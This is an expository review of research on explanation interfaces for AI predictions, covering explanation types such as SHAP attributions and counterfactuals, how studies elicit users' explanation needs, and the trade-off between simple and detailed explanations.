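# What users ask of AI explanation interfaces: simplicity, personalisation, follow-up questions and their trade-offs

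## Explanations of AI predictions and the people who read them

An explanation interface is the part of an AI system that shows a person why a model made a prediction and lets them inspect or ask about that prediction. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that seeks to make complicated models understandable. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) divide the work into two stages: an algorithm generates an explanation, and an interface then presents it. Their review of the design literature finds that developers often treat presentation as secondary, which leaves people outside the development team with systems they cannot use well.

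A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a category or a number. A learning algorithm uses records of past cases with known outcomes to fit the rule that connects them, so developers do not write the rule themselves. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) studies a public tool of this sort. The tool takes a woman's age, the length of her infertility and a few other facts available before in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and graphs her cumulative chance of a live birth over six treatment cycles. Its model is based on UK records of 113,873 women. The graph shows a patient how likely a birth is, but she needs an explanation to learn which of her details raised or lowered the figure, and by how much.

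A hypothetical tool estimates people's risk of diabetes from their weight, age, smoking and exercise. It predicts 31% for one user, while its average prediction across all users is 12%. The user can see that the figure is high but doesn't know why.

### Types of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. For the diabetes user, the shares are +9 points for weight, +6 for age, +5 for smoking and −1 for exercise. They add up to 19 points, the gap between the average of 12% and this user's 31%. The negative share means this user's exercise habits lowered the prediction slightly.

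Many interfaces compute such shares with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess about a person before any inputs are known. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which inputs were revealed before it. Revealing the diabetes user's weight first might raise the expected prediction from 12% to 19%, a step of 7 points. Revealing it after age might add 11 points, if the model treats excess weight as more dangerous in older people. Since there is no reason to prefer one order over another, SHAP averages the step for weight over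 all of them (24 orders, with four inputs), which gives 9 points here. Every order starts at 12% and ends at 31%, so the averaged shares add up to the 19-point gap.

The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so in practice software estimates the shares. Lundberg and Lee describe one shortcut that treats the inputs as independent, which weight and exercise seldom are. Readers can also infer more from the figures than they show. For example, a user might take the 9 points for weight as the amount their risk would fall if they lost weight, but an attribution does not show what would happen if an input changed. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) treats this kind of misreading as a neglected problem.

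A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. For the diabetes user, it might be "If you had weighed 12 kilograms less and not smoked, the tool would have predicted 18%." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions. Their opening example is a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. They also trained a small neural network on diabetes data, using eight measurements from women of Pima heritage, and asked what would have to differ for each woman to score 0.5. For one woman, the answer was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, which gave a score of 0.51. Many different changes can produce the same score, so the method searches for the smallest one,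 and someone has to decide how to measure size. Wachter and colleagues chose a distance measure that concentrates the change in one or two variables, because people can take in a short list.

A counterfactual of this kind describes the model, not causes in the world. It can still be useful. When Wachter and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades, the counterfactuals for two black students included changing their race to white. No student can act on that, but it shows that the model's predictions depend on race. The lack of causal information matters more when readers want advice. *Sibyl* (2021) reports interviews with 19 child-welfare screeners. Several of their wishes concerned the reasons behind a risk score. They were also interested in what could change about a child to lower the risk, but the model could not provide this because its developers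 had not trained it on causal relationships.

Explanation by similar cases compares the user with people in the records. The diabetes tool might report that 16 of the 50 people most like this user developed diabetes. Readers need little technical knowledge to understand this, but it does not show how the tool decides which people are alike. *EUCA* (2021), a design framework for non-technical users, summarises an experiment with 1,150 people on an online drawing and guessing platform. Those who saw similar examples felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always have that effect, because they exposed the system's limitations.

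All of these are local explanations, which explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. It might show that age affects the diabetes tool's predictions more than any other input, even though weight contributes more to this user's prediction. An interface that shows both kinds of explanation side by side has to make the difference clear. People reading their own results seem to care mostly about local explanations. In the IVF study, participants raised no concerns about how the tool worked for others until an interviewer prompted them.

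One interface can offer several types of explanation together. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) gave five people with healthcare backgrounds SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and what-if analysis for a single heart-disease model.

### Developers, professionals and laypeople

Developers use explanations to find faults in a model. They know what its inputs represent and can inspect how it works. End users work with the model's predictions or live with the consequences, but did not build it. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) note in *X-SYS* that organisations deploying XAI often prioritise technical staff, so local explanation methods serve mainly as internal debugging tools. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the problem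 arises at hand-off, when engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent account. Decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether the data apply to their own setting.

End users also differ in what they know. A doctor with no training in machine learning may still know what a serum insulin level is and which values are implausible. A patient may know neither, but may know a good deal about their own history that the model was never given. In feedback on the IVF tool, all 14 healthcare professionals found the results understandable, compared with 78% of the 48 patients. These percentages are rough because the groups were small and self-selected. The comments suggest that one reason for the difference is that many patients were unsure what the tool meant by a "cycle", a term they needed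 to understand to read the graph. The interface defined the word, but patients appear to have missed the definition or found it unclear.

### Requirements and the evidence for them

An explanation need is one thing a user wants explained, which researchers usually record as a question, such as "Why is my figure so high?" A requirement is a property the interface should have, which researchers derive from what users say or do. Turning a need into a requirement takes judgement, because the same question could lead a designer to list the contributing factors or to show a comparison with other people of the same age.

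Whether a study can show that meeting a requirement helps users depends on what the researchers measured. One measure is stated preference, or what people say they want. Weitz, Zellner and André (2022), in *What Do End-Users Really Want?*, surveyed 92 people in the United States about a phone app that classifies its user as stressed or not stressed. Participants saw mock-ups of three explanations. One let them change the inputs and watch the result, one displayed the inputs at sizes that reflected their influence, and one, "ask-the-app", took questions. For daily use, 56.8% preferred ask-the-app, 23.5% the display of inputs and 19.8% the adjustable version. Satisfaction ratings for the three did not differ significantly. The mock-ups had no working model behind them, so the survey could measure which explanations people liked the look of, but not what they would have learned from them.

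In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants viewed visual explanations with and without accompanying text written by a language model. With the text, they rated both their own understanding and their trust higher, and the analysis linked the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding. These ratings don't measure whether participants read the visualisations correctly. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, raises this bias as a challenge to such results.

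Researchers measure understanding with questions that have a correct answer. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes questions about facts and terms, questions that ask people to predict the system's behaviour, and questions that people must answer in their own words. For the diabetes tool, a researcher could ask what the 12% refers to, whether the prediction would rise or fall for an otherwise identical non-smoker, and why this user's figure is above average. Multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, since people may guess the right answer or recognise one they could not have produced.

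Researchers can also measure performance, meaning how well people do a task when given an explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared actionable explanations, which people could apply to the task, with placebic ones, which looked like explanations but had no useful content, and with no explanation at all. Actionable explanations raised scores, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Participants' ratings did not differ between the groups, so anyone relying on the ratings alone would have concluded that empty explanations worked as well as useful ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test performance. Its participants knew little about the subject, Social Security, and the system acted as their teacher, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to a doctor reading a risk score.

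The IVF study measured both perceived understanding and performance on comprehension questions in the same people. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived understanding averaged 0.86 and comprehension 0.76, and the two were negatively correlated (−0.4). Perceived understanding was positively correlated with trust (0.75). Eleven participants are too few to establish even the direction of the relation between perceived understanding and comprehension, but the results show why one measure should not replace the other.

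### Faithfulness and overreliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and utility, which is whether it helps them reach their goal. A readable, persuasive explanation can still misdescribe the model. If the diabetes interface swapped the shares for weight and smoking, the figures would still add up to 19 points and a doctor would find them just as believable. Users cannot normally detect such an error from the screen, so asking them whether an explanation is good does not measure its faithfulness. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model and hide its failures.

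Overreliance is accepting a prediction when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. It is harder to call a 31% risk of diabetes wrong, because the user could develop the disease or not under that prediction. The error is clearer when an input is wrong, for example if the tool still lists the user as a smoker years after they quit. A doctor who acts on the 31% in that case relies on it too much, and could have noticed the error from the +5 for smoking.

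The opposite error is underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish both errors from trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. People sometimes have to rely on systems they distrust. Frequent agreement with an accurate system doesn't prove good judgement either, since a person who accepts all its advice will also usually be right. In the 22 papers they reviewed, the design changes tested improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

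### Four requests

Weitz and colleagues drew up seven requirements from their participants' preferences and comments on the stress app. Four are broad: the interface should be quick and easy to understand, its explanations should be detailed enough, the content should be personalised, and users should be able to ask follow-up questions. The other three are seeing the effect of a changed value, adding context to a measurement, and having the inputs explained. These mostly specify what a detailed explanation, or one open to questions, would include.

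Other studies report the same requests. Survey respondents in *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) preferred explanations that begin with a concise summary, and the five experts interviewed for the same study suggested letting users open further detail as they need it. One participant in the IVF study wanted the tool to be "more personalised", meaning it should take account of obesity, whereas Weitz and colleagues use the word to mean fitting an explanation to its recipient. Another participant asked why the percentage is higher after each cycle, but the tool's graph and short text offered no way to get an answer.

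## How users are asked what they need

Researchers and developers gather such requests through elicitation, the part of a software project where they find out what people need from a system. Nguyen's *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022) lists observation, interviews and focus groups as common methods. In most studies, researchers recruit people, show them a system or describe a situation, record what they want explained, sort the answers into categories, and write requirements based on them.

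Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2023), in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked people whether they understood why a recommendation system had suggested an item, what they thought the explanation might be, and how they would make a recommendation explainable. They concluded that users want non-technical explanations tailored to them, with more information on demand. Users also wanted to know what the system did with their personal data.

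The choice of participants and setting affects what users say they need. Nguyen warns that technical detail suited to an expert will overwhelm a layperson, and that the same people need different explanations when more is at stake.

### Explanation cards

*EUCA* describes a study of 32 adults aged 19 to 73 who had no technical knowledge of AI, recruited in 2019 through advertisements in libraries, community centres and online boards around Vancouver. The researchers wrote four situations in which a layperson might use a prediction: selling a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. Storyboards gave participants reasons to want an explanation. In the diabetes task, the user might receive a high risk estimate despite good health and no family history, might want to lower the risk, or might know that an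 insurer could use the prediction to set their premium.

In the first of two interview rounds, participants said whether they would accept the AI's help, whether they wanted an explanation, and what they wanted to know. The researchers waited until the second round to lay out cards covering 12 forms of explanation and background information. These included a bar chart of feature attributions, a similar case, a set of if-then rules, the model's accuracy and a description of its data. For each goal, participants picked the cards they found useful, ranked them and combined them. They could also alter a card or draw a new one. The researchers had filled in the cards by hand, not with output from a working model.

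Cards let laypeople point to a kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual, that they cannot ask for by name. Existing algorithms can produce every form of explanation on the cards, so engineers can build what users choose. *EUCA* cites a clinical decision-support project whose designers considered only users' requirements and arrived at a solution that was technically unachievable.

The drawback is that people choose among the options in front of them. A participant who ranks the bar chart first prefers it to the other cards, but an explanation that nobody thought to draw might have served them better. This problem doesn't affect answers from the open first round. The blank cards are a weaker safeguard, because participants reached them after seeing the finished designs and probably drew something similar.

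The recordings came to 2,175 minutes. Two researchers separately coded the same transcript, assigning a category to each relevant passage. They had not yet settled what the categories meant, and their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After clarifying definitions, merging overlapping categories and removing redundant ones, they reached 0.88 on two more transcripts.

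*Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) turned the findings into requirements. Participants thought that explaining a prediction through similar cases was close to how people make decisions, but they needed to compare the cases' features side by side. Some mistook a typical case for a similar one. With counterfactuals, users should be able to set the outcome they want and limit which inputs may change. Requirements also varied with the user's goal. A person who wants a better outcome needs to see the inputs they can control, while someone writing a report needs a summary of the main factors. People who already agreed with the prediction sometimes needed no explanation.

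Participants judged the AI by comparing the inputs it treated as important with what they already knew. Jin and colleagues turned this requirement into a technical measure called "verifiability", which scores how well an explanation supports that comparison. Treating the participants' habit as a requirement calls for some caution, because *EUCA* also lists confirmation bias among the drawbacks of feature attributions. A diabetes user who believes that weight matters most may accept a chart just because it puts weight at the top. Making the comparison easier would meet the requirement but could also make this mistake more likely.

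### Interviews, focus groups and surveys compared

The *EUCA* interviews averaged 67 minutes per participant. A focus group gathers several people at once, and an online survey can reach hundreds. In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) compared interviews, focus groups and online surveys at a large German IT consulting company. The software was a web-based personnel management system, not an AI predictor, so employees' needs concerned the interface, the subject matter and missing functions as well as the reasons for what the system did.

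Participants heard a short introduction to explainability and then named things they wanted explained. The researchers gave some participants a list of categories from the start and showed it to others only after they had answered openly. The list came from *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024), which classified 315 needs from a survey. The list's main categories are interaction, system behaviour, privacy and security, domain knowledge, and user interface.

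The researchers ran two focus groups of six people, one for each order, and 18 interviews, nine for each order. The survey used only the open-first version. Of the 895 people who started it, 277 finished and 188 gave responses that the researchers counted as valid. The excluded responses included nonsense, such as a row of question marks, but also real answers like "I have no needs". Leaving those answers out raises the average number of needs per person and hides how many employees were content without explanations.

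The table shows how many distinct needs each method produced, first per participant and then per hour of effort. Effort includes the moderator's time as well as the participants'.

| Measure and method | No list | List from the start | List after open questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per participant: interviews | 10.7 | 11.7 | 14.8 |
| Per participant: focus groups | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Per participant: survey | 1.7 | not tested | 1.9 |
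| Per hour: interviews | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| Per hour: focus groups | 5.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Per hour: survey | 9.2 | not tested | 9.3 |

Obaidi and colleagues write hourly rates as clock times, so their 12:42 means 12.7 needs per hour (96 needs in 7.57 hours). In the text, they attribute this rate to the interviews that used the list from the start, but it comes from the interviews without a list.

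Interviews did best on both measures. The survey produced the most distinct needs overall, with 364 compared to 133 from the nine open-first interviews and 27 from the open-first focus group. The focus groups' count per person was low partly because six people shared a session of just over 70 minutes. The effort figures exclude recruitment and analysis, and for the survey they appear to exclude the time of the 707 people who gave up or whose answers the researchers discarded.

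The effect of the list is harder to judge. The "no list" and "list after open questions" columns describe the same people at two points in a session, so the second count could only go up. In the interviews, the list added 37 needs in about four hours, or roughly nine an hour, which was slower than with the open questions. The people who saw the list first were different from those who saw it later. The gap of 14.8 to 11.7 amounts to 28 needs across nine interviewees, which a few talkative people could produce. The researchers ran no significance tests.

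The list did draw out topics that people seldom raised themselves. Interviewees in the open-first group named no privacy or security needs before they saw the list and three afterwards. In the survey, the number of such needs rose from one to four. The numbers are small, but an interface for health predictions might need to cover privacy even if few users bring it up unprompted.

The three methods produced largely different needs. Including the list shown after open questions, there were nearly 500 distinct needs, of which 336 appeared only in the survey, 105 only in the interviews and 22 only in the focus group. The survey and interviews shared 25, and the focus group shared one or two with each of the others. Obaidi and colleagues take this as evidence that each method brings out its own kind of need and recommend combining surveys with interviews, as the healthcare-review study did with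 its survey and five expert interviews. But employees may have had far more questions than any one sample would reveal, in which case a second round of interviews might have differed from the first almost as much as the methods differed from each other. Comparing two rounds of interviews would help to separate these explanations.

Counting distinct needs also gives a trivial question the same weight as an urgent one. It ignores repetition, which is useful to designers because it shows which questions are common. In the survey, about a fifth of the needs had come up before, and the most frequent need came up 17 times.

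One main coder sorted the answers and consulted a second in doubtful cases, but nobody measured their agreement. This matters because the number of distinct needs, the hourly rates and the overlap all depend on when a coder treats two remarks as the same, and *EUCA*'s first agreement score was only 0.43.

### Question banks

A question bank is a list of questions users might ask about an AI system, which designers can use to check what an interface should be able to answer. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built the most influential one, the XAI Question Bank. They started by reviewing existing explanation methods and working out which question each could answer, then added questions about a model's data, output and performance. The table applies the resulting nine categories to the diabetes tool.

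| Category | Example question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whose records did the developers use? | Description of the training data |
| Output | What does 31% mean? | Description of the prediction |
| Performance | How accurate is the tool? | Accuracy figures |
| How | Which inputs matter most overall? | Global ranking of the inputs |
| Why | Why is my risk 31%? | Feature attribution |
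| Why not | Why is it not 12%, like the average? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What if I stopped smoking? | Display of the prediction as an input changes |
| How to be that | What would bring it down to 18%? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How far could my weight change without altering the prediction? | Rule describing when the prediction holds |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM, who had worked on AI products and spoke for users based on their experience with them. Each practitioner first listed questions that users would ask, then discussed cards showing the categories. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. The researchers set aside another 22 as too specific to one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. From the remaining 24, they drew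 five new questions for an "others" category.

The bank's 73% match with the practitioners' questions looks good, but the practitioners knew users' needs only second-hand. Only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions, so many practitioners had had little chance to watch users work with such explanations. Some also doubted the bank's premise. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around the decision.

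Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, checked whether the question bank covered the needs people expressed while using a system. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an AI image-retrieval tool, working on tasks from their own research and thinking aloud. The researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. Three of the researchers then compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions and recorded needs that no question covered.

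They added 11 questions and a category for the user interface. Participants wanted to know what a button did, whether they could upload their own pictures, how many images the tool could recommend, and why it had shown certain images before they had entered anything. They also often asked who had made the tool. Some of these questions have little to do with how a model reaches a prediction, which may be why the original question bank, which started from algorithms, didn't include them. But users who don't understand the controls can't make much use of the explanation. Patients in the IVF study had a similar problem with the word "cycle".

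The original questions were also hard to apply. Sipos and colleagues repeatedly assigned the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" They wrote definitions and examples for every question, but did not test whether outsiders found these easier to understand. Their extension is based on one profession and one retrieval tool, so it cannot show which needs are common among people who receive a health or credit prediction.

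In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied people whom such predictions might affect. They recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people, care workers and a doctor, and gave each person one of two cases. One was a system that Austria's public employment agency had developed to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, but never put into live use. The other was a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people in care. Participants imagined they were citizens voting on whether to adopt the system, and could question a researcher for half an hour before deciding.

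Participants asked whatever they liked for the first 15 minutes, then had a shortened version of the XAI Question Bank for the next 15. The researchers coded 388 questions into four groups: 69 about the system's context, 89 about its use, 43 about data and 187 about its specifications. They published the result as the XAI Novice Question Bank. Its main additions concern the system's purpose and consequences, who is responsible for it, how it fits into an organisation, what it costs, and whether personal data are safe. Participants asked 18 questions about why anyone wanted to introduce the system.

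The two phases show how much a question bank can steer people. Most of the questions about data, and many about technical specifications, came only after participants saw the bank. So did all seven questions about how reliable the predictions were, although people had asked about errors and limitations unprompted. The bank also caused new confusion. After reading it, participants asked 14 questions about terms such as "algorithm" and "bias", and one did not understand what it meant to "train" a system on data. Counting both phases together would overstate laypeople's initial interest in training data. The bank may still have helped them notice something that mattered to their vote.

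The questions people asked also depended heavily on the case. Of 31 questions about which personal features the system considered, 28 were about the employment system. Of 31 about practical operation, such as whether one could shower with the device, 30 were about the wristband. Eleven of the twelve people in the wristband case voted to adopt it. In the employment case, five voted to adopt the system, six voted against and one abstained. People who saw high risks tended to ask about the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. A question bank based only on a popular product could therefore miss what people ask when they suspect that a system will be used against them.

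Participants also rated their own understanding before and after the session. It rose for four people, fell for six and stayed the same for thirteen, and one did not answer the second time. Confidence in the decision rose for nine. One job-seeker whose rating fell said the conversation had made them realise how little they understood. Schmude and colleagues did not test what participants had learned, so a lower rating could mean confusion or a more accurate view of what they did not know. The initial ratings give some support to the second explanation, since only four of the 24 said at the start that they did not understand the system well, and one person with a high rating based it on late-night television programmes about AI.

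The closing interviews revealed a more basic problem with asking users what they need. Several participants felt they were missing something but could not say what, and the researchers call these gaps blind spots. Others wanted to rely on someone else's judgement and asked whether the researcher would have voted yes. A few said they would not care about the system even if an agency used it on them, partly because they thought their view would not count. A list of the questions people ask will leave out all three difficulties unless researchers also record why people stopped asking.

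### Scenarios and intended actions

Another approach is to ask what people would do with an explanation. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined using an AI recommendation to choose a drug dose at a large hospital, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Both groups described their tasks and goals, then saw a mock interface designed to resemble software from their own work. Its buttons did nothing, so participants had to say what they expected each one to do and how they would use the result.

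From 737 quotes, the researchers derived 60 actions and 12 categories of information. The information includes the variables the model used, the sources of its data, the qualifications of its makers, other users' experiences, and ways to get help. If a colleague had rejected the AI's recommendation, one doctor would give that rejection different weight depending on whether the colleague was a third-year trainee or a pain specialist. Another expected a reply to a medical question within 20 minutes, while a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy any faith in the tool. Details like these are nearly finished requirements because a designer can directly check, for example, whether a reply arrives within 20 minutes.

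The researchers counted 2,190 "mental state actions", such as comparing a recommendation with other knowledge or deciding to trust it, compared with 200 interactions with the AI and 270 actions elsewhere, such as calling a pharmacist. These totals come from coding what participants said, so they do not show how often people would do these things at work. A broad definition of "action" also partly explains the imbalance. The researchers counted one doctor's statement, "I think I would trust the application more", even though the doctor admitted that this was not an active verb.

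The most common category was information from trusted sources outside the system, such as research papers and teaching standards. Many participants relied on a search bar in the mock interface that linked to these sources. They may well have wanted this material anyway, but the result resembles the effect of the cards, because the researchers had shown them a solution before asking what they needed.

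The quotes were hard to code because participants used "the system" for the model, the explanation and the interface together. If a doctor says the system does not fit the way doctors work, a developer might change the model when the complaint was about a missing contact button. Mansi and colleagues went back to the quotes and wrote definitions that followed the participants' usage.

Their catalogue can also make an expectation testable. Suppose the designers of the diabetes tool show the +5 for smoking so that doctors will check whether the patient still smokes. The designers can then observe whether doctors check. If doctors only say they feel better informed, the explanation has not had its intended effect.

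Scenarios are prone to hypothetical bias, where people judge less accurately because they have to imagine the situation. Deters, Droste and Schneider note in *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation* that people usually need an explanation when they are confused or frustrated. They consider it unreasonable to ask people where they will get stuck in software that does not exist yet. Mansi and colleagues reduced the problem by using familiar work and asking participants to draw on past experience. Participants who voted on adopting the wristband had to imagine more, although most had experience of comparable systems.

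### Explanations that cost nothing

People also tend to say yes when someone offers them an explanation. Agreeing in an interview takes little effort, whereas every explanation in a working interface takes time and attention. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) call this tendency the "why-not mentality" in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, and add that unnecessary explanations can cause stress, increase mental load and lower trust by revealing flaws. Personas, such as the typical users that Weitz and colleagues derived from the stress-app survey, can have the same bias if they are based on answers to such offers.

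Some evidence suggests that actual demand is lower. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* reports that people do not naturally accept explanations in everyday applications. Participants in Jin and colleagues' study could do without explanations when they agreed with the AI. In *Quantifying the Demand for Explainability*, Weber, Hußmann and Eiband developed a survey scale to measure demand in different domains and user groups. The scale gives more information than a yes-or-no question, but respondents can still give a high rating without having to give anything up for it.

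One remedy, proposed by Deters, Droste and colleagues (2023) in *Explanations on Demand*, is to find users' actual needs by tracking which explanations they request. Their participants used a system in which an explainer was available at every point. Each request interrupted their work, so they had a reason not to ask for everything. The 2025 paper calls the approach impractical because developers would have to write explanations for every part of a system before they knew which ones anyone wanted. This would be very expensive for a large interface.

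Another idea is to detect the need for explanation from the body. *On the Pulse of Requirements Elicitation* reports an experiment in which nine people wore a biometric watch while they worked in Microsoft Excel. Three tasks were meant to provoke a need for explanation. The researchers looked for signs of difficulty in the screen recordings, such as long pauses and wrong inputs, and compared their timing with the watch data. Five people had difficulty rotating text by 45 degrees, and seven had difficulty with a chart that came out differently from the instructions. The researchers had also expected people to need an explanation of the term "pivot table" in the third task, but the recordings showed no such need in anyone.

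The watch did not detect the needs reliably. Sudden changes in blood volume pulse coincided with six of the seven needs in the chart task but only one of the five in the rotation task, and 73% of the 112 changes were false alarms. Skin conductance, which rises with stress, was more precise, with 13 of its 19 peaks coinciding with a need. But its peaks coincided with only four of the seven needs in the chart task and one of the five in the rotation task, and four of the nine participants had no peaks. Deters and colleagues suggest pooling data from many users, since a peak that several people share at the same point is less likely to be a false alarm. This might locate a confusing screen, but it would not reveal which question the users had.

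*Identifying Explanation Needs* drew on 66 participants' memories of software they had used, so they did not have to imagine a system. They named the three pieces of software they had used most recently, reported up to five explanation needs for each, and described what they had done and felt when each need arose. From the answers, the researchers compiled 17 signs in users' behaviour, 8 system events and 14 emotions or physical reactions. One sign is a repeated error, because a single wrong password may be a typing mistake, but after several failed attempts the user probably needs an explanation. Software can record many of these signs without special equipment, both in a prototype and after release.

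The participants supplied the signs from memory, and the survey did not test how well those signs predict a need. One sign is moving back and forth between two screens. A user of the diabetes tool who does this may be unable to find out why the figure is 31%, or may be comparing this year's result with last year's.

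## Quick comprehension and sufficient detail

Users want to understand explanation interfaces quickly and still get enough information. A designer can cut text to make an interface quicker to understand, or add text to give more detail. Users rarely say how much information is enough, so researchers have to test explanations of different lengths and kinds.

### Requests for simplicity

*Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* surveyed 60 people about a proposed system that would summarise patients' reviews of doctors and hospitals, classify each review as positive or negative, and explain the classification. Eighteen people (30%) named ease of use as a reason to adopt the system. Seventeen (28%) named complexity as a reason to avoid it, and 18 named inaccuracy. These figures count only the people who raised a point unprompted, so others may have agreed with it. Many of the remarks,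 such as "easy to navigate", were about the whole system rather than its explanations.

Five people complained about receiving too much information. Another respondent would reject a system that was "complex and harder than skimming reviews myself". This remark implies that a summary and its explanation must take less effort than the reading they replace, which is already modest. Of the respondents who read reviews, 43% skimmed them, and about half spent between four and ten minutes.

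When asked about format, 45% of respondents preferred text combined with visuals or keywords, 27% text alone, 20% highlighted keywords and 8% graphs alone. The paper treats these answers as support for a short text with further detail underneath. But the question was about the medium, and someone who prefers text with a chart may want to see both at once.

The sample was also unusual in that 95% of respondents had a degree and 70% rated their knowledge of AI as intermediate or advanced, though 85% had never used a tool of this kind. One respondent wanted the system to suit "non-technical users, like my mother", but the survey reached few such people.

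Users sometimes prefer no explanation. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed 12 people in the United States without a technical background about explanations of why a search engine shows the results it does. Ten thought an explanation would not help with a search that has a single clear answer, such as the date of an election. One said it would "clutter the website". For searches meant to teach them about a topic, nine thought an explanation would be very helpful and three somewhat helpful, but they still wanted it to be short. One participant described searching as "hit and run" and said a helpful explanation would have to be a very quick read.

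None of the 12 interviewees asked for explanations before the interviewer introduced the idea, and two never fully understood the term. When asked what would help them judge search results, the interviewees suggested page previews, better descriptions and signs that a source was credible. This is some evidence for the worry that people accept explanations mainly because someone offers them.

People may also trust simple answers too much. Juneja and colleagues mention that in 2017 Google answered a search for "presidents in the klan" with the names of American presidents, although there is no evidence that any president belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. The hypothetical diabetes tool also gives a simple answer, a single percentage. Its users would probably want more explanation than someone looking up an election date, since the search participants cared most about explanations for medical and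 other high-stakes topics.

### What makes an explanation slow to read

Length is only one reason an explanation takes time to understand. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how many seconds different kinds of complexity added to the time people took to use an explanation. They hand-wrote the explanations as sets of if-then rules that resembled the output of a learning algorithm. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy.

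In three tasks, participants used the rules to work out what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, and decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. In one pair of experiments, the researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten and the number of items each rule recommended from two to five. In another pair, they introduced one, three or five new concepts. In a third pair, they repeated the same conditions in two to five rules. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

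| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---:|---:|
| One more rule | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concept written out in full each time, not defined once and then named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra rules. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either setting. According to the paper's text, length had a significant effect only with meals, but in its table the effect of length meets the corrected significance threshold only with medicines.

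The researchers were surprised that writing a concept out saved time, because they had expected names to help. Suppose an explanation of diabetes risk defines "metabolic strain" as high blood pressure or a large waist, and then uses the term twice. On this evidence, people would read it faster if it mentioned blood pressure and waist size both times. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make a text harder to scan. However, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, and a name might save time in a longer text that uses it often. The questions also required participants to work through every concept, whereas a patient can skip the ones that seem irrelevant.

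None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking longer. The analysis also included only 367 of the 900 recruits, mainly because the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. A patient who finds an explanation hard may give up instead of spending another 20 seconds on it.

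Speed and accuracy also depended on the question. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would alter the answer than to work out a recommendation, and they were right less often. Someone who wonders how stopping smoking would change their diabetes estimate is asking this harder kind of question. A text in which readers can quickly find which inputs mattered may therefore be slow to use for other purposes.

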